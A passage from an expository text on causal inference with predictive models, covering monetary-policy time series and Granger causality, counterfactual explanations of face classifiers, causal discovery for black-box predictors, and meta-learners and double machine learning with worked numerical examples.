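E[Yₜ₊ₕ | Aₜ = a, Xₜ, Hₜ] = E[Yₜ₊ₕ(a) | Aₜ = a, Xₜ, Hₜ] = E[Yₜ₊ₕ(a) | Xₜ, Hₜ].

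The first equality follows from consistency, which means that in periods when the treatment was a, the recorded outcome is the outcome on the branch for a. The second follows from the assumption, which implies that periods with treatment a are no different, on that branch, from other periods with the same past and features. Repeating this for a′ and subtracting gives the theorem. The reasoning is the same as for the back-door criterion, with histories in place of groups of customers, and averaging over the histories likewise gives the effect for the whole population.

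Carlson and Shephard's Theorem 1 describes when the assumptions hold in a system of equations whose noise is independent from one period to the next. The fourth assumption holds if the noise in the treatment rule is independent of the noise in the outcome, given the past and the current features. If the treatment is the interest rate and the outcome is inflation, whatever else moves the rate must not also move inflation. Their condition for branch-randomisation is much harder to meet, because the treatment has to be pure noise, unrelated to anything that came before.

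The theorem establishes identification, but estimation requires further assumptions. No complete history Hₜ occurs twice, so there are no periods with the same history to compare. Carlson and Shephard therefore also assume that only the last m periods matter and that the system behaves the same way at all dates. A single regression on the treatment, the features and the last m periods can then estimate the predictions.

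### A policy rate that responds to inflation

Suppose that a central bank sets its rate r each quarter after seeing the previous quarter's inflation π:

rₜ = 0.5·πₜ₋₁ + vₜ

πₜ = 0.9·πₜ₋₁ − 0.2·rₜ + wₜ

Both variables are in percentage points above or below their long-run averages. The noise terms are independent and have variances of 0.25 for v and 0.35 for w, so inflation has a variance of 1. Raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by 0.2 points in the same quarter. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that 80% of any change in inflation carries over to the next quarter, so the effect is −0.16 points after one quarter and −0.13 points after two.

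| Quarters ahead | Forecast difference, rate only | Forecast difference, rate and last quarter's inflation | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.70 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | +0.56 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 2 | +0.45 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The forecasts in the second column compare a rate one point higher with an unchanged one, and their difference has the wrong sign for the effect of raising the rate. When the rate is one point higher, the previous quarter's inflation was on average one point higher too, so the difference is 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The forecasts are correct as predictions, since someone who hears only that the rate is high should expect high inflation, but a bank that cut its rate to bring inflation down would be making a mistake. Branch-sequential randomisation holds here although branch-randomisation fails, so including last quarter's inflation is enough to make the difference causal.

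Adding variables from after the rate decision biases the estimate again. At one quarter ahead, the direct effect is 0.9 × −0.2 = −0.18. The total effect is slightly smaller in magnitude because lower inflation leads the bank to set the next rate 0.1 points lower, which raises inflation by 0.02. If an analyst adds the next quarter's rate to the model to isolate the direct effect, the forecast difference becomes −0.13, which matches neither effect. This happens because the next rate responds to this quarter's inflation and so carries information about the noise wₜ, which also affects later inflation.

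The example also depends on vₜ, because if the bank followed its rule exactly, the rate would always be half of last quarter's inflation and positivity would fail. Carlson and Shephard point out that when a policymaker always takes the best action given the past, no randomness remains in the treatment. Such a policymaker's records can't be used to learn what the policy does without assuming a particular form for the equations.

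### What the order of events settles

A forecast uses only inputs from before the outcome. A later event cannot cause an earlier one, so a forecast always meets the condition that the outcome affects none of the features.

But a forecast used to represent what decision-makers knew must be made before they decide. *Anticipatory Monetary Policy and the ‘Price Puzzle’* (2017), a study from the Reserve Bank of Australia, uses the bank's forecasts to represent what its board knew when it set the interest rate. The bank finished the published forecasts a few days after each decision, so they could include reactions to it. They differed only trivially from the forecasts the board had seen before the meeting, but without that comparison it would have been unclear whether they showed what the board knew beforehand.

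People can also respond to a treatment before it happens. If shoppers stock up ahead of an announced tax rise, sales respond to a tax that is not yet in force. The potential system rules out such early responses. Dating the treatment from the announcement would put the treatment before the response again.

Even when the treatment precedes the outcome, the two may share an earlier common cause. Suppose that half the variance of vₜ comes from news about oil prices, which the bank sees but the data omit. Suppose also that news bad enough to make the bank raise the rate by one point would by itself add one point to inflation. Among quarters with the same past inflation, a rate one point higher then comes with news that adds half a point to inflation on average. The forecast difference becomes −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3, even though the model includes past inflation and every input precedes the outcome.

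### Granger causality

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test for causation that also relies on time order. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, give the definition. A series X Granger-causes a series Y if the past of X improves predictions that already use the past of Y,

Var(Yₜ₊₁ | past of X, past of Y) < Var(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y),

and if the improvement remains when the predictions also use every other available series. In the original version, an analyst fits one linear regression with past values of X and one without, and tests whether the first fits better than chance would explain.

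Carlson and Shephard regard Granger causality as a definition of prediction, and they quote Granger's remark that it is "based entirely on the predictability of some series". It concerns whether a variable makes forecasts more accurate, whereas Theorem 2 concerns whether the difference between two forecasts equals an effect. One can be true without the other. In the policy rate example, the rate affects inflation within the same quarter. Once a forecast uses last quarter's inflation, adding the rates from earlier quarters doesn't improve it, so the rate does not Granger-cause inflation, even though each extra point lowers inflation by 0.2. Butler and colleagues explain that an analyst can allow for such immediate effects by also using the current value of X. Using the current rate improves the forecast in this example, but it also improves the forecast in the version with oil news, where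 the forecast difference has the wrong sign.

A series can Granger-cause another without affecting it. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) describes a hidden variable that affects x after two periods and y after four. As a result, x helps predict y two periods ahead, but changing x would not affect y.

Butler and colleagues also give an example in which an effect seems to Granger-cause its cause:

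Xₜ = 3.9·Xₜ₋₁(1 − Xₜ₋₁)

Yₜ = 3.7·Yₜ₋₁(1 − Yₜ₋₁ − 0.2·Xₜ₋₁)

X affects Y, and Y never affects X. But rearranging the second equation gives Xₜ₋₁ from two successive values of Y, and the first equation then gives Xₜ. The history of Y is therefore enough to predict X, and Butler and colleagues conclude that a test would find that Y Granger-causes X. By their own definition, however, Y must improve on a forecast made from the past of X, and it can't improve on a perfect one. Here the last value of X determines the next exactly, so the false finding arises when the forecast from X's past is imperfect, for instance because the measurements of X contain errors.

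### Central banks that know more than the data

Carlson and Shephard's paper is entirely theoretical. Other researchers have used the same kind of assumption to study monetary policy, where the main worry is that a central bank acts on information missing from the data.

In the Reserve Bank of Australia's study, which uses Australian data from 1990 to 2015, a policy rate one percentage point higher predicts quarterly inflation 0.18 points higher in the next quarter, with a standard error of 0.064. The model also includes output, commodity prices, the exchange rate and past inflation. Economists call this result the price puzzle because nearly all of them expect higher rates to reduce inflation. A survey cited in the study found it in half of 70 studies covering 31 countries. The usual explanation, as in the oil example, is that the bank expects inflation and raises the rate, but not by enough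 to prevent it.

If that is right, adding the bank's own forecasts should solve the problem, because they summarise what it knew. In 2004, Christina and David Romer did this for the United States by regressing changes in the policy rate on the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts and using the unexplained part as the treatment. The puzzle disappeared, as it did in British data. In Australian data it remained under the main specification and all 12 alternatives, and the Australian study found no explanation. The study does give a reason to doubt that higher rates really raise inflation, which is that inflation fell sharply after periods of very tight policy, such as 1989–90 in Australia. The assumption behind the forecast difference therefore remains in doubt, even with the bank's own forecasts among the inputs.

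Angrist, Jordà and Kuersteiner, in *Semiparametric Estimates of Monetary Policy Effects*, rely on financial markets instead. Prices on the day before a Federal Reserve announcement reflect what investors expect the Fed to do. The researchers assume that, given these prices and a few other variables, the remaining variation in the decision is unrelated to what would happen under any decision. This is the same as the fourth assumption, and they derive the same difference between two predictions. But to estimate the effects, they predict the decision instead of the outcome, and give more weight to decisions that were unlikely at the time. They discard decisions that their model gave a probability below 2.5%, where positivity nearly fails. Raising rates clearly slowed the economy, while cutting them had weaker effects. A linear forecasting model with one coefficient for the rate would have missed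 this asymmetry.

In *Semiparametric Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects from Observational Time Series*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that adjusting for recorded variables is ever enough. Their model of the American economy adjusts for 12 months of past values of 122 series, or 1,464 inputs, with only 468 months of data. But they argue that the Federal Reserve also responds to private forecasts that never become public. They therefore use the Romers' measure of unexplained rate changes as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment.

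With an instrument, the causal estimate is a ratio instead of a difference between two forecasts. In the simplest case, where the instrument and the treatment each have two values, the ratio is the instrument's effect on the forecast outcome divided by its effect on the forecast treatment. Carlson and Shephard's Theorem 3 shows that this ratio equals the treatment's average effect in periods when the instrument would change the treatment, provided that the instrument never pushes the treatment the opposite way.

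Assuming a linear response, Yu and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise in the monthly change in the one-year Treasury yield lowers housing starts by about 14% after six months and 15% after a year. For the change in inflation, most of their intervals include zero. The early responses of unemployment and industrial production had the wrong sign, but not after they excluded the spring of 1980, when a brief experiment with credit controls disrupted the economy.

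They also ran a simulation with a hidden confounder and a true effect of 0.485. Adjusting for the recorded past without the instrument overestimated the effect by 0.42 on average, and none of the 1,000 intervals at the 95% level contained the true effect. With the instrument, the average error was 0.01, and 93.5% of the intervals contained the true effect. The intervals without the instrument were a third as long, so the wrong estimates also looked more precise.

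## Photographs of faces: when a classifier can answer "what if" questions

A central bank can change the interest rate in its forecasting model because the rate is one of the model's inputs. A model that classifies photographs takes only pixels as inputs, so it has no separate input for smiling that could be changed. This can make even "what if" questions about the model's own output hard to answer. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) considers a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not, and asks whether it would still have labeled a smiling man attractive if he had not smiled. The question is about the classifier's prediction, not people's opinion of his face.

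### Classifiers that agree on every photograph

In their example, each person has three labelled features: gender F, smile S and high cheekbones C. These features, together with unlabelled factors such as lighting, produce the photograph X, and the classifier produces a prediction Ŷ. The quantity of interest is

P(Ŷ_{S=0} = 1 | X = x),

the probability that the person in photograph x would have received the label "attractive" without the smile. Everything downstream of the smile responds to the change, including the photograph.

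Here, a model is a full description of how the features, photographs and predictions arise, including the classifier. Hwang and colleagues call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that generate the same distribution of features, photographs and predictions also imply the same answer. This is Pearl's definition of identification, applied to the prediction instead of the outcome. A class can therefore qualify even if a smile affects its predictions quite differently from how it affects people.

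In their example of failure, one pixel-based classifier responds to the mouth and another to the eyes. Whatever makes a person smile also leaves another trace in the photograph. Suppose that this cause is a good mood, which shows around the eyes, and that people in the data smile exactly when they are in a good mood. The two classifiers then give every photograph in the data the same label, so no test on such photographs could distinguish them. But if a smiling man had instead kept a straight face because someone told him to, his mood would still show around his eyes. The first classifier would label him attractive with probability 0, and the second with probability 1.

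Hwang and colleagues prove that pixel-based models fail in this way for every labelled feature and every causal graph of the features. Their proof splits the answer into two parts: how the classifier labels each possible photograph, and which photograph would have existed if the person had not smiled. Anyone with access to the classifier can find the first part by running it. The second part is the obstacle, because the data contain no photograph of the same moment without the smile.

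One can edit the photograph instead. *OCCAM* (2026) describes a method that removes one concept from an image and measures how much the classifier's scores change. That change is a real effect of the edit. But removing the smile also requires deciding whether and how to change the eyes and cheeks, and the answer to the original question depends on that decision.

### Why labelled features are not enough

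A concept-based model predicts from labelled features rather than raw pixels. Suppose such a model calls a face attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. Smiling lifts the cheeks, so 60% of smiling people in the example have high cheekbones, compared with 30% of the others. At least two explanations for the high cheekbones fit these figures.

- In one, whether a person's cheekbones look high with a smile is unrelated to whether they look high without one. The probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3.
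- In the other, 60% of people have cheekbones that look high when they smile. Half of these people have cheekbones that look high without a smile too, and nobody else does.

The man in the photograph is smiling and has high cheekbones. Without the smile, the model would classify him as attractive only if his cheekbones still looked high. The probability of that is 0.3 under the first account and 0.5 under the second, even though the classifier and the data are the same in both.

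The data do narrow the answer to a range. Nothing confounds smiling and cheekbones in this example, so at most 30% of people can have cheekbones that look high both with and without a smile, which is half of the 60% whose cheekbones look high when they smile. Among smiling people with high cheekbones, the share who would keep the label without smiling must therefore lie between 0 and 0.5. Under Hwang and colleagues' definition, this is a failure because the definition requires a single answer.

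The problem arises partly because the question is about one person. Under either account, the model would classify 30% of people as attractive if nobody smiled, so the population average is identified here even though the answer for the man in the photograph is not. Loftus and colleagues' total dependence plots show averages of this kind.

Switching off the smile in the model's input while leaving cheekbones at "high" gives a third answer. The model still classifies the man as attractive with probability 1. An individual conditional expectation curve uses the same calculation, which correctly gives what the model would predict for an unsmiling man with high cheekbones. Hwang and colleagues ask a different question, in which his cheekbones may change when his smile does.

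### Choosing the features

Let T be the set of features that the classifier uses and W the set of features that the question changes. Let ND(W) be the features that no member of W affects, directly or through a chain. Theorem 1 states that the class of models using T is causally interpretable for the question if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W).

The classifier may use the features that a "what if" question changes and any features those changes don't affect. If the question changes the smile, the classifier may use smile and gender but not cheekbones, which smiling affects. Every labelled feature affects the photograph, so a classifier that uses pixels always fails, even if it also uses labelled features.

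The criterion gives these results for the face example:

| What the classifier uses | Changes with a single answer | Changes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | All |
| Gender, smile, cheekbones | Gender; cheekbones; gender and cheekbones; smile and cheekbones; all three | Smile; smile and gender |
| Gender, smile | All | None |

For the second row, the paper lists gender and smile where it should list smile and cheekbones. This must be a mistake, since the cheekbones can still change in response when gender and smile are changed.

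An analyst who wants a single answer to several questions, about changes W₁, W₂ and so on, can use at most the features in

(W₁ ∪ ND(W₁)) ∩ (W₂ ∪ ND(W₂)) ∩ …

Each question rules out certain features, and this set contains every feature that no question rules out. Hwang and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that it is the unique largest admissible set. To find it for the smile, the analyst needs to know only which features a smile affects, even if the features have hidden common causes. Smiling does not change age or hair colour, for example, so the model can include them alongside smile and gender.

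When the criterion holds, Theorem 3 gives a formula for the answer. For a model that uses smile and gender, it is

P(Ŷ_{S=0} | x) = Σ P(Ŷ | S = 0, f) P(s, f | x),

where the sum runs over the possible values s and f of smile and gender. A feature extractor, which is another model, estimates P(s, f | x) from the photograph. Suppose that it gives a 90% probability that the person is a man, and that the classifier calls unsmiling men attractive with probability 0.3 and unsmiling women with probability 0.5. The answer is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32.

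This plug-in calculation gives the right answer because the change would not have affected any of the remaining features. It is valid even with confounding, unlike an estimate of the total effect on the outcome. Suppose professional portraits show more smiles and also get higher ratings for other reasons. The model would then overstate how much smiling improves people's opinion of a face, but the calculation would still correctly describe the model's predictions.

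### The cost in accuracy

Theorem 4 describes a trade-off. Adding features to a classifier can only shrink the set of questions that have a single answer. The largest admissible set of features likewise can only shrink as questions are added. Answering more questions may therefore reduce accuracy, because a set of features can never allow a better prediction than a larger set that contains it.

However, leaving out cheekbones doesn't reduce accuracy if they add nothing to a prediction from smile and gender. Hwang and colleagues also point out that a user of the smile-and-gender model can ask "what if" questions about gender as well as smiling without dropping another feature.

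At the other extreme, a classifier that uses only gender satisfies the criterion for the smile. The answer is always that smiling would make no difference, which is true of that classifier but not very useful. Having a single answer is therefore only a minimum requirement for an explanation, since a classifier can meet it while using almost none of the information in the photograph.

The criterion is most useful before anyone has built the model. If a company already uses a classifier that has cheekbones as a feature, an analyst can train a second one without them, but the second classifier's response to a smile does not explain the first one's decisions.

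The theorem also treats the true features as the classifier's inputs, but in practice the extractor has to estimate them from pixels. Together, the extractor and classifier still turn a photograph into a label, so the result about pixel-based models applies to them. An extractor that uses the eyes to detect a smile would bring back the original problem. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the estimated features carry over into the answer, and they leave robust estimation to future work.

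### Digits with bars and celebrities with smiles

To compare the formula's results with the truth, Hwang and colleagues needed data with a known causal structure, so they generated 60,000 images of coloured handwritten digits, some with a bar at the top. The features are whether the digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), which of two colours it has, and whether there is a bar. Digit and colour are correlated, and a high digit makes a bar much more likely. The label is 1 if there is a bar or if the colour is the less common one for that group of digits. A random 10% of labels are then flipped.

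They trained four models with different features. The accuracies below are the highest possible ones, calculated from the equations that generated the data.

| Features | Highest possible accuracy | Single answer for changing the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, colour, bar | 90% | No |
| Digit, colour | 85% | Yes |
| Digit, bar | 73% | No |
| Digit | 69% | Yes |

The model with all three features was the most accurate in the experiment, and the model with only the digit was the least. The formula gave correct answers about changing the digit for the two models without the bar, but a large error for the model with all three features. The formula's answers about changing the colour were correct for all four models, because colour affects neither of the other features.

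The equations show that the error comes from leaving the bar in place when the digit changes. For example, an image might show a high digit in its less common colour, with a bar. If the digit had been low, the same colour would have been the common one, so the label would depend on the bar. The formula keeps the bar and predicts 1. But most of these bars would be absent if the digit were low, so the correct answer is usually 0.

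Hwang and colleagues then used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, including attractiveness. They assumed that smiling affects cheekbones and whether the mouth is open, and compared a model that uses smile and gender with two others that also use one or both of the affected features. A smile consistently raised the predicted attractiveness in the smile-and-gender model, but often did not in the other two.

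They note that the first result agrees with common sense, but this is weak support for the theory. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true answers for these faces. Consistency across photographs is also unsurprising, because they used a linear classifier. If such a classifier has only smile and gender as inputs and a smile raises one person's score, it raises everyone's. In the models with more features, the weights on the cheekbones and the open mouth may simply capture part of the smile's effect, and the formula holds those features fixed.

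### Finding the causes of a finished classifier's predictions

Often a user cannot redesign the classifier and wants to know which features drive its predictions. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) proposes a method for pixel-based classifiers that does not require access to the classifier itself. It requires only a set of images, the classifier's predictions for them, and labels for some high-level features.

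Their main concern is hidden confounding. A prediction depends only on the pixels, so nothing can confound the effect of the pixels on the prediction. But the user chooses which high-level features to label, and may leave out one that matters, such as the lighting. If lighting affects the prediction and is associated with a labelled feature, the labelled feature will look important even if the classifier doesn't use it.

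Sani and colleagues use an existing algorithm called FCI, which searches for causal graphs while allowing for hidden common causes. It starts by connecting every pair of variables. It then removes a connection whenever a test finds the two variables independent given some of the others, and uses the pattern of independences to determine the directions of as many arrows as it can. They supply one piece of background knowledge, which is that the prediction affects none of the features. Three kinds of connection are then possible between a feature Z and the prediction:

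| Connection | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → prediction | Z is a cause of the prediction, perhaps through other features |
| Z ↔ prediction | Z is not a cause, but a hidden factor affects both |
| Z ∘→ prediction | Z may be a cause, but the data cannot rule out hidden confounding |

Sani and colleagues tested the method on simulated images of circles, triangles, and horizontal and vertical bars, with a classifier built to respond only to the bars. The classifier was correct on 77.89% of 20,000 images. Triangles are associated with the prediction because a horizontal bar makes a triangle more likely. In images without a circle, a triangle appears 55% of the time with a horizontal bar and 12% of the time without one. The researchers then left horizontal bars out of the labelled features, making the bars a hidden confounder. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction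 and ruled out triangles.

The circles make this possible because they also make triangles more likely but have no connection with the bars. If triangles affected the prediction, circles would be associated with it too, and they are not. Without a variable like the circles, FCI might have been unable to determine whether triangles affect the prediction.

Sani and colleagues also applied the method to two neural networks. One sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 86.57% accuracy. Over 50 resampled versions of the data, FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes of the prediction. Methods that highlight important pixels can point to the wing, but they don't show whether its shape or its pattern matters.

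The other network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, with 74.55% accuracy on 55 test images. The most stable links were from three findings in the radiologists' reports: collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung, and infiltration. This evidence is less convincing because the data consisted of 120 images with pneumonia and 120 whose reports mentioned no findings, so every finding occurred only in patients with pneumonia. Even if the classifier recognised pneumonia by some other sign, its predictions would be associated with any of these findings. FCI can allow for this in principle, but the stability score also counts connections marked ∘→, which do not rule out confounding.

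Even a definite arrow would not show how much the prediction for a particular patient would change, or what effect treatment would have. In Sani and colleagues' graph, the disease causes the findings, and the findings affect the prediction through the image, so draining the fluid might change the classifier's output without curing the pneumonia.

To check a classifier, though, a user needs to know what causes its outputs. Sani and colleagues describe a study of a commercial skin cancer detector in which violet markings on an image changed the probability that the detector would classify a lesion as cancerous. The markings do not cause cancer, so their effect on the classification was a fault in the detector.

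### When the features are the model's inputs

*Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (Chen and Bhatia, 2025) considers the simpler case in which the features of interest are the model's inputs. In the paper's example, a model predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. In the graph of the world, the prescription has no effect on the symptom, as might happen if doctors prescribe a medication in response to the symptom. In the graph of the prediction, arrows run from the inputs to the predicted symptom. Changing the prescription in the patient's record can therefore change the prediction, even though changing the medication would not change the symptom.

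A model's prediction affects none of its inputs, and no hidden variable confounds the prediction with them. Chen and Bhatia call an input a direct cause of the prediction if setting it to some value, with all other inputs held fixed, changes the distribution of the prediction. They prove that, if every combination of inputs can occur, an input is a direct cause exactly when it is associated with the prediction given all the other inputs. A user with enough records of inputs and predictions can therefore find the direct causes without experimenting on the model.

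There may be too many combinations of the other inputs to compare. With 100 other inputs, each coded 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰. Chen and Bhatia therefore give two assumptions, either of which makes tests on smaller sets of inputs sufficient. One is that the independences in the data exactly match those of some causal graph. The other is a weak form of faithfulness, in which every direct cause remains associated with the prediction no matter which other inputs one conditions on. Under either one, the direct causes are the smallest set of inputs that makes all the others irrelevant to the prediction.

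Chen and Bhatia tested several search algorithms on 100,000 cases from random networks of 100 variables. When both assumptions held, average accuracy was 93% to 97% with seven direct causes and 85% to 90% with ten. When only the first was sure to hold, accuracy fell from 87% to 71% as the networks became denser. These figures somewhat overstate the algorithms' accuracy, because when an algorithm returned too many causes, they kept only the true number, choosing those with the strongest statistical evidence. The data also came from the random networks, not from trained predictive models. If some combinations of a trained model's inputs never occur, records alone may not show which inputs it uses, but someone who can run the model could enter the missing combinations.

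## Predictive models against dedicated causal estimators: the 2023 simulation

Running a classifier shows how its output responds to an input, but an effect on the outcome itself has to be estimated from data. If the data identify the effect, it can be estimated with either a plug-in estimate from an ordinary predictive model or a dedicated causal estimator, and a simulation with a known effect can show which comes closer. Li and colleagues ran such a simulation in 2023 to test their theorem about models that contain every direct cause, and found no difference between the two kinds of method. Whether that result would hold for other data depends on the problems that dedicated estimators were designed to solve.

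### One model or two

Let the treatment X be 0 or 1, and let W be a set of other features that meets the back-door criterion. The methods below combine up to four predictions:

- μ₁(w) = E[Y | X = 1, W = w], the average outcome of treated cases with features w
- μ₀(w) = E[Y | X = 0, W = w], the same for untreated cases
- m(w) = E[Y | W = w], the average outcome whatever the treatment
- e(w) = P(X = 1 | W = w), the probability of treatment, or propensity score

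These are the nuisance functions, and any supervised learning algorithm can estimate them. A hat, as in μ̂₁, marks an estimate. The target is the conditional average effect τ(w) = μ₁(w) − μ₀(w), or its average over everyone.

Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, call the plug-in estimate the S-learner, because it uses a single model μ̂(x, w) with the treatment among its inputs:

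τ̂(w) = μ̂(1, w) − μ̂(0, w).

Averaging the S-learner's estimated effects over all cases, which epidemiologists call g-computation, gives the difference between two points on a partial dependence curve. The S-learner handles the treatment like any other feature, so a random forest may never split on it, and the estimated effect is then zero. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) points out that a linear regression gives everyone the same effect unless the analyst adds interaction terms between the treatment and other features.

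The T-learner trains two models, one on the treated cases and one on the untreated, and subtracts:

τ̂(w) = μ̂₁(w) − μ̂₀(w).

Fitting separate models to the treated and untreated cases cannot overlook the treatment, but it can produce false differences between the groups. Künzel and colleagues give an example with ten treated cases, many untreated ones and a true effect of 1 for everybody. With so few treated cases, a careful analyst fits a straight line to them. The untreated cases are numerous enough to reveal two jumps in the outcome, so the analyst fits a curve with jumps. Each choice is sensible, but the estimated effect is the difference between the line and the curve, so it has jumps even though the true effect is constant.

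Künzel and colleagues designed the X-learner for such cases. It has three stages.

1. Estimate μ̂₀ and μ̂₁ as in the T-learner.
2. Estimate an effect for each case by replacing the outcome that nobody observed with a prediction. This gives Y − μ̂₀(W) for a treated case and μ̂₁(W) − Y for an untreated one. Then train one model to predict these effects from W among the treated cases (τ̂₁) and another among the untreated cases (τ̂₀).
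3. Combine the two, usually with the propensity score as the weight: τ̂(w) = ê(w)·τ̂₀(w) + (1 − ê(w))·τ̂₁(w).

If 5% of cases are treated, τ̂₁ gets 95% of the weight. It relies on μ̂₀, which can be estimated well from the many untreated cases. The analyst can also fit a simple model in the second stage, since effects often vary less than outcomes do. Künzel and colleagues proved that if the effect is linear in the features and untreated cases are plentiful enough, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of treated cases. The T-learner's error can shrink more slowly, for example in proportion to n^(−2/3), in which case eight times as many treated cases would divide the error by four instead of eight.

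### Regularisation bias

Most machine learning algorithms regularise, which means they keep the fitted function simple to avoid fitting noise. They may shrink coefficients towards zero, drop weak features or stop growing a tree early. This usually improves predictions, but the estimated effect of the treatment can then include the effect of a confounder.

Suppose that a treatment X has no effect on the outcome, and that a confounder C has a coefficient of 0.2:

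Y = 0·X + 0.2·C + noise.

All three variables are standardised, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between X and C is 0.9. The best model has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If an algorithm drops C, X stands in for it and gets a coefficient of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The mean squared error rises by only

0.2² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.0076.

The predictions are less than 1% worse, but the model now shows an effect of 0.18 for a treatment that does nothing.

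An algorithm can easily keep the wrong feature. In about a quarter of samples of 200 cases, X will be more strongly correlated with the outcome than C is. Algorithms that shrink coefficients make a milder version of this mistake. Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. With λ = 0.1 and unlimited data, it gives X a coefficient of 0.045 and increases the squared error by only 0.0006.

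With fewer than about 125 cases, leaving C out improves both the average prediction and the average accuracy of the estimated effect, because X and C are so alike that estimating both coefficients adds a lot of noise. But leaving C out also makes the reported uncertainty wrong. With 125 cases, the standard error of the coefficient of X would be about 0.09, so the false effect would be two standard errors from zero, and a 95% confidence interval would miss the true value about half the time.

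Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, show that the problem can persist in large samples. They write the outcome as

Y = θX + g(W) + noise,

where θ is the effect and g(W) is the contribution of the other features. A simple approach is to learn ĝ with a flexible algorithm, subtract it from the outcome and regress what remains on X. Any error in ĝ that is correlated with the treatment then goes straight into the estimate of θ. In the example above, an algorithm that learned 0.1·C instead of 0.2·C would leave a false effect of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Flexible algorithms learn g more slowly than the standard error of θ shrinks, so with more data the bias can become larger relative to the standard error. Chernozhukov and colleagues ran a simulation in which a random forest learned g, a smooth function of a few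 variables. The estimates of θ were badly biased.

### Predicting the treatment as well

In the example, C hardly helps to predict the outcome but helps a lot to predict the treatment, X. Leaving C out raises the mean squared error for X from 0.19 to 1, so any sensible algorithm would keep it when predicting X. Double machine learning uses this prediction of the treatment.

1. Train a model m̂ to predict the outcome from W, without the treatment.
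2. Train a model ê to predict the treatment from W.
3. Subtract both predictions and regress what is left of the outcome on what is left of the treatment:

θ̂ = Σᵢ (Xᵢ − ê(Wᵢ))(Yᵢ − m̂(Wᵢ)) / Σᵢ (Xᵢ − ê(Wᵢ))².

The treatment need not be binary here. If it is continuous, e(w) is its average among cases with features w.

Suppose the treatment model learns a·C, where the truth is 0.9·C, and the outcome model learns b·C, where the truth is 0.2·C. With unlimited data for step 3, the estimated effect is

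(0.9 − a)(0.2 − b) / (0.19 + (0.9 − a)²).

| Treatment model (truth 0.9·C) | Outcome model (truth 0.2·C) | Estimated effect (truth 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9·C | Drops C | 0 |
| Drops C | 0.2·C | 0 |
| 0.8·C | 0.1·C | 0.05 |
| 0.8·C | Drops C | 0.10 |
| Drops C | Drops C | 0.18 |

The numerator multiplies the two errors, so the estimate is right if either model is right. Multiplying also reduces the harm from moderate errors in both. If each error shrinks at the slow rate of n^(−1/4), their product shrinks at n^(−1/2), as fast as ordinary sampling error. If each error shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/4), the bias becomes negligible in large samples and the usual confidence intervals are valid. Chernozhukov and colleagues again used random forests on the same simulated data and found that this kind of estimator was approximately unbiased.

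Formulas that are insensitive in this way to small errors in the nuisance functions are called Neyman-orthogonal, and *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) lists them for six common targets. They do not remove the need for data. In the example, the confounder accounts for 81% of the variation in the treatment, which leaves only 19% for estimating the treatment's effect.

The R-learner extends this idea to effects that vary. If Y = μ₀(W) + X·τ(W) + noise, then averaging over the treatment gives m(W) = μ₀(W) + e(W)·τ(W). Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

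Y − m(W) = (X − e(W))·τ(W) + noise.

The R-learner therefore looks for the function τ that minimises

Σᵢ [(Yᵢ − m̂(Wᵢ)) − (Xᵢ − ê(Wᵢ))·τ(Wᵢ)]².

If τ has to be the same for everyone, the answer is the double machine learning estimate.

A causal forest estimates τ(w) with trees. Each causal tree splits the data where the effects on the two sides differ most, whereas an ordinary regression tree splits where the outcomes differ most. To estimate the effect for a new case, the forest weights each past case by how often it falls into the same final group, or leaf, as the new one. The version that builds on double machine learning applies the formula for θ̂ with these weights. Many causal forests are "honest", which means that one part of the data determines the splits and another part supplies the estimates within the leaves. Using the same data for both would tend to exaggerate the differences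 in effects, because the splits were chosen to make those differences large.

### Correcting a plug-in estimate

Another group of methods starts from the plug-in estimate and uses the model's own errors to correct it. The best known is augmented inverse probability weighting, or AIPW. For each case it calculates

φ = μ̂₁(W) − μ̂₀(W) + X·(Y − μ̂₁(W)) / ê(W) − (1 − X)·(Y − μ̂₀(W)) / (1 − ê(W)),

and the average of φ is the estimated average effect. The first two terms are the plug-in estimate. The others add up the prediction errors, giving more weight to cases whose treatment was unlikely, because those cases represent many similar ones that received the other treatment.

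The first coupon shop shows how the correction works. Suppose the outcome model leaves out loyalty and predicts that 62% of customers with a coupon and 38% of those without one will buy. The plug-in estimate is then 0.24, which is wrong. Suppose also that the propensity model correctly estimates that 80% of loyal customers and 20% of the others received a coupon.

| Customers | Buyers | Buyers predicted | Error | Probability of what they received | Weighted error |
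|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, coupon | 280 | 248 | +32 | 0.8 | +40 |
| Other, coupon | 30 | 62 | −32 | 0.2 | −160 |
| Loyal, no coupon | 70 | 38 | +32 | 0.2 | +160 |
| Other, no coupon | 120 | 152 | −32 | 0.8 | −40 |

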